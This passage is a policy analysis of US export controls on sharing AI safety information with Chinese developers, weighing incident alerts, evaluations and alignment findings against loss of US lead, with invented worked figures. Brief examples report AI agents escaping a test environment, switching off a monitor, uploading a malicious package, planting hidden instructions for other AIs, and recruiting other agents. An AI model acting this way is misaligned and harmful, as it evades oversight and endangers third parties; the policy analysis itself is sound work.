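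Such a test may not stay valuable for long. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September, two months after the Kimi K3 results, so at least one Chinese developer had reached that level without an export exception. That developer, Zhipu, is on the Entity List, so an exception that covered listed firms would allow American hacking tests to reach the company with the best open-weight model for hacking. Moonshot shows that a developer can use such a test to make a model safer, but the recipient decides whether to train the model to hack better or to remove the skill.

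Incident alerts leak the least because they can be useful without explaining how a model works. "Thieves have copied our model, so watch for these internet addresses" teaches the recipient nothing about training. An alert may still reveal that a capability exists. If an American company warned that an unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment, Chinese developers would learn that the model was skilled enough to do it, though not how to build one like it. Follow-up messages leak more. If the company explains how it retrained the model not to break out again, it is sharing an alignment finding, even if the message is labeled an incident alert.

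## When does the safety gain outweigh the leak?

Sharing a safety document with a Chinese developer lowers risk overall if it removes more danger than the lost US lead adds. Incident alerts probably meet this condition under most plausible estimates. Tests and alignment findings are less clear, and depend mainly on how many weeks of lead the US would lose by sharing them and whether American companies would have used those weeks to make AI safer.

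### A break-even test

The comparison needs four quantities:

- d is the cut in the chance of a catastrophe if the recipient uses the item.
- b is the share of that gain lost because the recipient deploys safer systems faster.
- m is the number of months of US lead lost.
- h is the added chance of a catastrophe for each month of lead lost.

Sharing lowers risk overall if (1 − b) × d is greater than m × h.

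Nobody has measured these quantities for a real document, so all the figures in the worked cases are invented. In each case, h is 0.1 percentage points, so losing a month of lead adds a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The gain, the cost and d are also in percentage points.

| Item | d | b | m | Gain: (1 − b) × d | Cost: m × h | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.001 | Yes |
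| Test method without its questions | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Test method with questions and scoring | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.050 | No |
| Alignment method | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | No |

The alert's safety gain easily outweighs the leak, because sharing the alert shortens the lead by only about seven hours. The alignment method offers the largest safety gain, but the leak still outweighs it, because faster deployment cancels half the gain and sharing the method shortens the lead by a month.

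The next table gives the value at which each answer would change if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Item | d | b | m | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Falls to 0.0011 | Rises to 0.95 | Rises to 0.18 | Rises to 1.8 |
| Test method without its questions | Falls to 0.0125 | Rises to 0.67 | Rises to 0.24 | Rises to 0.24 |
| Test method with questions and scoring | Rises to 0.0625 | Falls to −0.67 | Falls to 0.24 | Falls to 0.048 |
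| Alignment method | Rises to 0.20 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.05 |

A negative b would mean the item made the recipient more cautious. For example, a developer that received a test could delay a release because its model failed it.

The alert would still pass if h were 17 times larger, but smaller changes could reverse the other three answers. Someone who values a month of lead at 0.3 points instead of 0.1 should withhold even the test method without its questions, while someone who values it at 0.04 should share all four items.

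Alignment findings vary most in how much they leak. Sharing the hypothetical fix for a model that switched off its monitor would shorten the lead by about two days, or 0.06 months, which is well within the half-month limit. A memo revealing something like OpenAI's unreleased reasoning model might shorten it by six months. If a company couldn't distinguish the two kinds of memo, its average leak would exceed the limit once about 7 percent of its memos were of the second kind.

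The test also assumes that the recipient uses the item for safety. A developer might study a safety test to learn how to get more out of its model and never run it as a safety check. The information would then leak without any safety gain. With the figures above, sharing the test method without its questions makes sense only if the chance that the recipient uses it for safety is above 42 percent, while the threshold for sharing the alert is 6 percent.

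### Would Chinese developers find it anyway?

If Chinese researchers would soon make the same discovery themselves, sharing it produces a smaller safety gain as well as a smaller leak. Their likely progress is a common reply to worries about leakage, but it is a weaker argument for sharing than it seems. If a Chinese lab would have found the whole alignment method in six months, sharing it brings forward both the safety benefit and the capability by six months. Both sides of the test shrink in the same proportion, so the answer stays the same. RAND's response, that even a few months of lead could matter, concerns only the leak.

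Rediscovery changes the answer only if the lab would find one part sooner than the other. Suppose it would work out the capability part of the alignment method in three months and the safety part in a year. If both effects build up evenly over that year, the harm from the leak falls by three quarters, from 0.100 to 0.025, because the lab would have had the capability part after three months anyway. The safety gain, still 0.050, now outweighs the harm. If the two times were swapped, the gain would fall to 0.0125 while the harm stayed at 0.100, making the case for sharing much worse.

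It isn't obvious whether the safety part or the capability part is more likely to reach China first. Customers pay for capability, so a lab short of computing power will probably look for the capability part first. But researchers publish much of their safety work, while companies guard their training methods, so the safety part may arrive sooner.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the view that leaks fade. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. In the simplest version of the model, where each side's own research proceeds at a constant speed, half the effect of a one-time leak disappears in about six and a half months. The leak narrows the gap, so the follower has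 less to copy later.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower's safety knowledge does not catch up this way but grows at half the leader's normal rate. Shared safety information would therefore help the follower for longer than the leak that came with it. That would favor sharing, but the copying rate and the safety growth rate are both assumptions. Gan chose the copying rate to match a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

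### Do safer systems make developers take more risk?

The input b measures risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but competition can make it stronger, because a developer that doesn't use its new safety margin to take more risks may lose to one that does.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors modeled this problem, and Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool. Each developer trades safety against performance, since more capable systems are riskier. A breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance. A developer can keep the same performance and be safer, or build a more capable system with the same risk as before. In some versions of the model, competition leads developers to trade the entire safety gain for performance, which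 makes b equal to 1.

The result is different for a developer already building the most capable system it can. It can't gain performance by taking more risk, so b is 0 and any safety improvement reduces the danger. A small safety finding may therefore do more good at a reckless developer than at a fairly careful one. Chinese labs that concentrate on capabilities and have too few chips may be close to this position. But the model assumes that the safety finding doesn't also raise the limit on performance, and some alignment methods do raise it.

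A breakthrough can even raise total risk, making b greater than 1. In the Trager model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gets a similar result more easily. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A modest safety improvement can lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement reduces risk. That point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, so hostility between the United States and China is not by itself a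 reason to expect a high b.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how safety research could instead encourage restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and they share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back together, because they can advance more quickly without getting ahead of safety knowledge. However, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can advance.

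In their model, by contrast, reducing the risk of getting ahead of safety makes racing more attractive. The effect of sharing therefore depends on the kind of item. A better test could speed up safety research and encourage patience, while a patch that makes an unready AI model less likely to cause a disaster could encourage a developer to release it.

### What the race models imply about a lead

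The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports the view that a lead makes the leader more careful. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity" varies between versions of the model, from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

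When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.4, the chance rises to 60 percent. But if the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes every precaution, and a small leak doesn't change the risk. So in this model, h is high when the race is close and zero when it is lopsided.

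Enmity matters as much as the lead. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 would take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries as one way to build trust. The break-even test leaves out this benefit, and it also leaves out bargains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some discoveries in return for a follower's promise not to pursue the most dangerous technology. A license exception would not require such a promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

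Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits AI poorly because people around the world use weaker Chinese models. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the loser cause one too, and let luck affect who wins. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less each side invests in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In one version with maximum enmity, making both sides equally responsible for the outcome halves their safety levels.

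The models give conflicting answers on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities, which matters for alerts that reveal what an unreleased AI model can do. Armstrong and colleagues found that the safest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In one version with two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster is 50 percent in that case and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared full knowledge with a more realistic case in which each side knows only its own capability. They found full knowledge safer unless even a small lead almost guaranteed victory. Rivals cut corners when they learn they are close, but feel less pressure to do so when they learn they are far apart. For example, the United States pursued its satellite program more urgently after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

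Fudenberg and Koh also favor openness, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a large lead before its rival responds. These effects make the break-even test least reliable for alerts that disclose a new capability. Alerts that report only a theft or a faulty test machine do not have this problem.

### Does a US lead buy time for safety?

People who want to protect the US lead argue that a company with a rival close behind will skip safety tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and would make governments reluctant to regulate them. It argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially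 from these policies. Its argument also relies heavily on the danger of AI-powered repression and military force, so h will be higher for readers who count those harms as catastrophes.

Gan's model of two countries shows how valuable a lead could be. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety while the follower keeps going, the chance falls to 29 percent. Each month of pause therefore lowers the chance by an average of about 4 percentage points, which is 40 times the h in the worked cases. With h that high, the leak would outweigh the safety gain even for the incident alert, although d would presumably be much higher too in such a dangerous world.

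This result depends on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country has built AI that outperforms human experts in every field, perhaps because that country can then defend against everyone else's systems. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it reaches the same point, most of the benefit disappears. With a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent under the first assumption and 79 percent under the second. The second assumption makes the US lead less valuable and the safety of Chinese models more important, and both changes strengthen the case for sharing.

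A lead provides extra time only if the leader slows down, and American companies also race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates that three competing labs would get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and that a rule limiting the research speed of all three would stretch it to 69 months. On September 29, 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. If they continue without such a limit, they would use much of an extra month of lead over China to compete with each other, and h would be low.

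Delay isn't always safer, either. In Gan's model, if AI systems in use created danger at a constant rate and training stronger ones created none, slower development would only prolong the exposure.

Critics of the race object more broadly that trying to stay ahead creates the danger a lead is supposed to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of war and loss of control over AI as high for a US government project to win the race, and as low for building the means for an internationally coordinated halt and then using them. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt.

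The lead may also be hard to keep. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, yet on one measure the best American model's advantage shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Later estimates still find a gap of several months, so this is better evidence that the lead is hard to widen than that it is about to vanish. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. If that assumption is wrong, losing a month of the lead now matters less.

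A larger US lead could make China's behavior more dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable follower that is close behind a hostile leader may gamble on an unsafe system because it can't win otherwise. The danger falls if the follower catches up, which would make h negative. But if the follower is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, it doesn't gamble, so a very large lead could be safer than a moderate one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that people take more risks when they are losing. This doesn't settle the sign of h, because an American company that loses its lead might react the same way.

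### What evidence would settle each input

American companies could learn a good deal about d without sending anything to China. A company could apply an alignment method to one of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models on its own computers and see whether the model's behavior improves. It is harder to estimate how much that improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe. No experiment can measure this directly, so the estimate would have to come from expert forecasts, preferably by people with no stake in the answer.

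An experiment could also estimate m. Two teams of engineers, each with as much computing power as a Chinese lab, would try to reach the same level of capability using published research, but only one team would get the safety memo. The difference in their finishing times would roughly measure how many months the memo saves. The engineers must not already know American companies' secrets.

Researchers could estimate b by studying whether developers shortened their testing, gave models more access to other systems, or released models they would previously have held back after earlier safety methods became available. Human-feedback training would be an obvious case, though its effect on capability would make the results hard to interpret. For Chinese developers, it would help to know whether any has delayed a release after a failed safety test.

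The best evidence on h would be whether American companies become more careful when their lead grows. Researchers could compare changes in the measured gap with how long American companies test their next models. They would have to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of competition among American companies, which may well be stronger. A binding commitment to use part of any lead for safety would also be evidence for a higher h and would strengthen the case for withholding anything that leaks more than a few days of progress.

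## Could existing licenses and exceptions do the job?

Existing rules could handle most planned exchanges of safety information, and guidance from BIS would clear up many doubtful cases. But a company still has no quick and dependable way to send a detailed warning to a firm on the Entity List. An ordinary license exception would not provide one either, because it would lift controls on what an exporter sends but not the Entity List's restrictions on who can receive it. BIS faced the same problem after it listed Huawei in 2019, and took five years and three rules to solve it.

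| Existing route | Speed | Certainty for the sender | Reaches listed firms? | Control over leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | About two months on average | High once BIS grants it | Rarely, because BIS usually presumes it should refuse | Strong, since officials review each request |
| Multiyear license | Slow to obtain, then immediate | High for the recipients it names | Rarely, because BIS usually presumes it should refuse | Strong if it describes the information narrowly |
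| BIS advisory opinion | Slow to obtain, then immediate | Moderate, because BIS can withdraw it | Only for information outside the EAR | Permits nothing new |
| General guidance | Immediate once BIS publishes it | Moderate, because BIS can withdraw it | Only for information outside the EAR | Permits nothing new |
| License Exception GOV | Immediate once a suitable government program exists | Low until BIS says which programs qualify | Doubtful | Strong, since a US agency approves the transfer |
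| Government channel | Depends on officials in both countries | High, since the company deals only with Washington | Yes, if Beijing passes the message on | Strong before the message leaves, weak afterwards |

### Licenses are too slow for alerts

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, according to the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The average in 2023 was 38 days. An AI incident can spread much faster than BIS processes a license. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour.

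BIS calls its 2025 performance expeditious because the law allows 90 days and the government was shut down for 43 days that year. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (US-China Business Council, 2026) reports a survey in which some companies had waited one to two years for a license. Most said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before the current administration. These companies want faster approvals, so they have an interest in reporting delays, but trade with allies has slowed too. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics, 2026) cites industry data showing that licenses to send chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes delays partly to the Commerce Department's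 loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff.

A request to send safety information to a listed firm would probably take longer than average, because agencies could easily disagree about something like an alignment memo for Zhipu. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that other agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation once BIS refers an application to them. If they disagree, the application goes to an interagency committee, and then to a more senior one if necessary.

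A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on certain license applications involving listed firms, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expects those applications to take longer as a result.

A multiyear license avoids the wait if a company applies before anything goes wrong. But the company has to know in advance who will need the information, and each American company would need its own license. Sharing information with most unlisted Chinese firms usually doesn't require a license, and BIS would probably refuse to license sharing with listed ones. Multiyear licenses are therefore most useful for letting a company test a model's weapons knowledge with the same foreign specialists year after year.

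### What BIS could settle by giving advice

In an advisory opinion, BIS answers a question about how the rules apply, while general guidance is addressed to all exporters. Neither can waive a license requirement, but either could settle some cases where companies don't know whether they need a license.

Incident alerts would benefit most. BIS could confirm that a message does not count as technology under its rules if it says only what happened, which systems are in danger and whom to contact. An American company could then send that message to Zhipu within minutes. BIS would have more trouble extending this to repair instructions, because its definition of technology mentions repair. It could at least promise a same-day answer on whether an alert needs a license. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for guaranteed response times for evaluations, and the case for such guarantees is stronger for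 alerts.

Guidance of this kind would not increase leakage, because it would only explain what companies may already send. Its weakness is that BIS can change its mind. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage in Tech*, BIS posted a general advisory opinion in August 2019, after the Huawei listing, and withdrew it the following June when it issued a rule on standards work. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a harsher example, since it conflicted with three opinions on remote access that BIS had never withdrawn. A company could reasonably rely on guidance to send one alert, but promising a Chinese developer several years of alerts on that basis would be risky.

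### What the US government could send

License Exception GOV mainly covers exports by and for governments. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* allows a US agency to export items for its own official use. It also allows an agency to export items for a program with a foreign government, if the program has a legal basis and the President can control it by other means. CAISI could probably use this provision to warn Beijing if the US–China notification mechanism counts as such a program.

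CAISI could not use GOV simply to forward a company's report, though, because the exception does not apply when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government. If CAISI reads the report, decides that Beijing needs to know and writes its own warning, it is probably acting for the government. But GOV does not cover sending the company's memo to a Chinese developer as a favor to the company.

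Another part of GOV would let the company send the information itself. The two governments would need an arrangement already in operation, and the company would need a contract with the US agency responsible for it. That agency would also have to authorize the specific items and recipients in writing. This is the closest the current rules come to a license exception for sharing safety information with China, and it gives officials a lot of control. It excludes anything controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons, so it could cover a test for deception but not one containing controlled details of ricin production. GOV also does not by itself remove the Entity List's restrictions on a listed recipient.

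The rest of GOV is less useful. One part covers "cooperating governments", which do not include China's. Sending the information through the United Nations would not help, because its members include non-cooperating governments. Another part lets engineers discuss controlled technology with foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. BIS could write a similar provision for international AI inspectors, but governments would have to create an inspectorate first.

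If a company reports a danger to CAISI, US officials can remove sensitive details before warning the Chinese government, which can pass the warning to Zhipu without Zhipu dealing with an American company. But US officials can't stop the Chinese government from also giving the warning to its military. A channel like this suits short alerts much better than evaluation protocols, because engineers usually need to ask each other questions about how a test works.

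### The rule on technical standards

The closest precedent for an AI safety exception is BIS's rule on technical standards, such as the specifications that let different companies' phones use the same network. When BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, American companies needed a license to give it anything subject to the EAR, including unpublished technology they might discuss at a standards meeting attended by Huawei's engineers. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary general license so that American companies could keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei.

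That license was due to expire in August 2020. In June, BIS replaced the license's provision on standards with a rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), which covered Huawei and 114 of its listed affiliates. The rule let companies release certain technology to them for "the revision or development of a 'standard' in a 'standards organization,'" according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Allows U.S. Companies to Work with Huawei on Standards* (2020). The Commerce Department stressed that the rule did not cover disclosures "for commercial purposes".

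The 2020 rule was too narrow to solve the problem. Other listed firms took part in the same standards bodies, and American companies often did not know who the other participants worked for. Many of these companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies became less willing to meet in the United States. In September 2022, BIS extended the permission to all firms listed under section 744.11, the main Entity List provision. But it left other end-user controls in place, and more than 400 firms added since the 2020 rule had been listed under other provisions.

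With its July 2024 rule, BIS stopped adjusting the permission and took the activity out of the EAR. Technology released for a "standards-related activity" is now "not subject to the EAR" if it meets two conditions:

- The technology is EAR99, is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to a few specified categories. These cover cryptography and, since October 2024, some spacecraft technology.
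- The standard is already "published", or the activity "occurs with the intent that the resulting standard will be 'published.'"

The exclusion removes every end-user control in the EAR, including the Entity List, for the information it covers. BIS justified it by arguing that losing American influence over standards was a bigger threat to national security than releasing "low-level technology and software" to listed firms. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI safety, because a private memo to Zhipu wouldn't help the United States shape a standard. BIS would have to argue that the memo itself makes Americans safer.

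One organization complained to BIS that under the 2022 rule it was missing "potentially time-sensitive information about cyber incidents, threats, and vulnerabilities". Another commenter pointed out that listed firms also find security flaws, and may not share what they find if other companies shut them out. The same could happen in AI. Zhipu might discover a dangerous fault before any American developer does, and would have less reason to warn companies that can't reply with technical details.

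### Could the standards rule already cover AI tests?

The 2024 BIS rule may already cover some evaluation protocols. Its definition of standards work is broad enough to include writing a standard, interpreting it and checking whether a product meets it. Suppose a standards body that includes Zhipu decides to publish a method for testing whether models deceive their users. An American company could explain an unpublished EAR99 test to Zhipu's engineers without a license if it did so to help write or apply that standard.

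Parts of the exchange might remain private. One commenter described "plugfests", confidential events where competing companies test unreleased products together and share technical details to make them compatible. BIS agreed with most of the comments in that group, though it did not mention plugfests in its reply. If BIS accepts plugfests, AI companies could perhaps publish a testing standard while keeping some test questions confidential. They should ask BIS before relying on this.

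The rule would not cover much else. A test that contains controlled information about producing ricin fails the first condition, and an alignment finding qualifies only if it contributes to a particular standard. Some commenters asked BIS to include general exchanges about emerging issues, but the definition does not mention them. A company might argue that sending an alert in a published reporting format "applies" a standard, but that argument seems weak, and the company would have to rely on it, untested, in an emergency.

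The rule's deeper limitation as a model for an AI safety exception is that it relies on eventual publication. Standards work is meant to produce a public result, so a listed firm usually gains only early access or background detail. A safety exception would matter most for information that companies cannot publish. BIS could copy the rule's limits on sensitive technology and its focus on purpose, but it would need a safeguard to replace publication.

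### Defining information by its purpose

The cybersecurity controls are a better model for defining an incident alert. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added controls on technology for developing "intrusion software". In 2015, BIS proposed a rule to implement them and received almost 300 comments. Many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate security research. Someone reporting a flaw may need to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and the proposed controls could have required a license for that explanation.

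The United States renegotiated with the group. In 2017, the members excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted the exclusion in *Information Security Controls* (2021). HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) reproduces the definitions. Incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those people, or analyzing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".

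Both definitions depend on whether the recipient can help fix the problem. An AI version could cover sending necessary information about an AI incident to the people responsible for containing it. A company could then tell a Chinese developer how to close a hole in its test machines, but could explain how the escaped model was trained only if the developer needed that to close the hole. BIS also reserved the power to ask exporters for information to check that they are using the exclusion properly.

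The cybersecurity provision would not solve the Entity List problem. It removes information from certain entries on the control list but leaves it subject to the EAR, so a company may still need a license to send a vulnerability report to a listed firm. Under eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, a company may send cyber tools that remain on the control list to a private Chinese firm to deal with a vulnerability or an incident, but not to a Chinese government body or a government-run research institution. A similar limit in an AI exception could exclude some of China's state-backed AI laboratories, as well as the officials who review models before release.

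Aviation offers a useful argument but no comparable provision to copy. When BIS explained its 2024 standards rule, it cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air safety standards. American and Russian regulators both take part in the agency, and some of its members are subject to US end-user controls, yet BIS considered American participation crucial to air safety. BIS has therefore accepted that safety can be a reason to work with an adversary's officials. But it was discussing international standards, and the EAR do not appear to have a separate exception for sharing aviation accident reports.

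### Why an ordinary exception would miss listed firms

A new safety exception in part 740 of the EAR, where most license exceptions are, could help a company send an unlisted Chinese firm a test containing controlled biology. It would do almost nothing for an ordinary alignment memo, which usually needs a license only if it is going to a listed firm such as Zhipu. For end-user restrictions like that one, BIS's *License Exceptions* refers exporters to part 744, which has its own rules.

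Sending the memo through an unlisted partner would not avoid the Entity List's license requirement, which also applies when a listed firm is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. No license exception can authorize an American engineer's advice if it breaks the rule against supporting military intelligence.

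Section 740.2 adds restrictions that apply to all license exceptions. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, a company can't use an exception if a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, BIS's list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. Companies can use only certain named exceptions to export advanced chip technology to China, so BIS would have to add the new exception to those exceptions to cover a safety report containing such technology.

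Another restriction could matter if BIS starts controlling AI models again. The EAR have a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS has decided to control but has not yet placed elsewhere on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use it for AI models with dangerous abilities. The only license exceptions available for items in this category are part of GOV and any exception written for the particular item. A general safety exception might therefore stop covering information about the most dangerous models soon after BIS began to control them.

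BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any license exception "without notice" to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and it can require a particular exporter to notify it before using one. These powers let BIS stop leaks quickly, but they also mean an American company could not guarantee a Chinese developer that alerts would continue.

BIS could let alerts reach listed firms by any of the methods it tried for standards. It could amend a single firm's entry, as it did with Huawei in 2020. This would let it permit alerts to Zhipu alone, but each new firm would need another amendment. Amending the general Entity List provision, as BIS did in 2022, would cover many firms at once. The information would stay subject to the EAR, so BIS could still require records and enforce its other end-user controls. An exclusion like the one in 2024 would give companies the most certainty,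 but BIS could not then use its military-intelligence rule to send a letter blocking a message, since that rule covers only items subject to the EAR.

The 2022 approach looks like the best starting point for evaluation protocols and alignment findings, because BIS would want records of what companies sent. An exclusion might be reasonable for short alerts, which reveal very little and must be sent quickly.

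### How BIS or Congress could make the change

BIS could act quickly once it had agreed on the text, because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The 2024 standards rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS invited comments afterwards. But BIS gave companies 90 days to prepare for the 2021 rule that created the cybersecurity exception, then postponed its start by another 45 days, to March 2022.

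Agreeing on the text could take much longer. After hearing that its 2020 standards rule was too narrow, BIS took two years to issue the next version. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, though BIS had signaled that more rules were coming. In an emergency, BIS could issue another temporary general license. The 2019 license came six days after the Huawei listing, which is still slow for an alert, so it would make sense to draft one in advance.

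Congress could make the permission more durable by writing it into the Export Control Reform Act, with limits on when BIS could suspend it. It could also set a much shorter deadline for safety applications than the current 90 days. Some members are already unhappy with licensing delays, and one bill says the delays can cause American exporters to lose business. Weapons information controlled by the State Department would need a separate change.

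To encourage information sharing, Congress gave companies antitrust protection in 2015 when they share certain information for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would offer similar protection for sharing information about AI security risks. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, and would need internal controls on how it used any information it received. An export exception could impose the same burden of proof. However, one of the risks the bill covers is the theft of American AI by China, so the bill doesn't suggest that Congress wants to share safety information with Chinese developers.

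An export exception would leave US data rules, investment rules and antitrust law in place. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust law may already deter AI companies from working together on safety.

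## How narrowly could the permitted category be defined?

BIS could define incident alerts narrowly and still leave them useful. Evaluation protocols are harder to define narrowly because the test questions are often the most valuable part. Alignment findings are harder still because a rule that bars sharing training methods leaves little that a Chinese developer would want. For all three, the safest definition would list exactly what may be shared and limit who may receive it.

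### Five ways to draw the line

A definition by subject would permit "AI safety information" or "AI incident reports" and leave companies to decide what the phrase covers. What they could share would depend heavily on whose definition BIS borrows. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which presents a reporting template for the OECD, includes breaches of intellectual property law in its definition of an AI incident. Under that definition, a company could call a copyright dispute an incident and send a Chinese developer details of its training data. Karson and Koh use a much narrower definition, which covers only emergencies that need a large-scale response. It would probably exclude the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, because PyPI's security tools quickly removed it, even though other developers could have learned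 from a warning about it.

A definition by purpose would depend on why the company is sending the information. The cybersecurity carve-out works partly this way, and Bloomfield and colleagues would similarly protect "bona fide" evaluations. But a sincere sender can still send too much. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. An engineer who wanted to help a Chinese developer block such instructions might attach the full text in good faith. If the text was unpublished and still worked, the recipient would get a tested attack.

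A closed list of permitted contents prevents this, but it leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee. In the same test, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the messages. A list written a month earlier would probably have had no field for one agent recruiting another. A field for "other information" would cover such cases, but it would also let an engineer include anything.

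BIS could instead limit the recipients or the channel. Either limit would work badly for alerts, because nobody knows in advance who will need one. The Mythos 5 package got into the systems of a security company that, according to Anthropic, the model did not know existed when it uploaded the package. A similar victim in China would almost certainly not be on any list of approved recipients. A recipient rule alone would also be too loose, because it would let a trusted Chinese tester lawfully receive a model's weights.

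A more direct approach would be to permit whatever lowers risk overall. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share a technique for stopping AI systems from copying and improving themselves without approval, if it reduced global risk and revealed no sensitive information. Lowering overall risk is a sensible goal for the people writing the rule, but a compliance officer has no way to apply that test to a particular memo.

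### A specimen provision

The wording below is an illustration that nobody has proposed. Its fields for alerts come mostly from the OECD template, which Karson and Koh suggest as a starting point for notices between the two governments. Perset and colleagues wrote the template to help policymakers learn from harm. It gives no guidance on preventing or correcting a problem, so the illustration adds fields for detection and repair.

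The definition must also set how far a danger must have developed before a company may report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among seven design choices, along with who sends and receives reports and what happens afterwards. The specimen definition includes what the OECD calls hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, because a warning about a stolen model is most useful before anyone has used the model.

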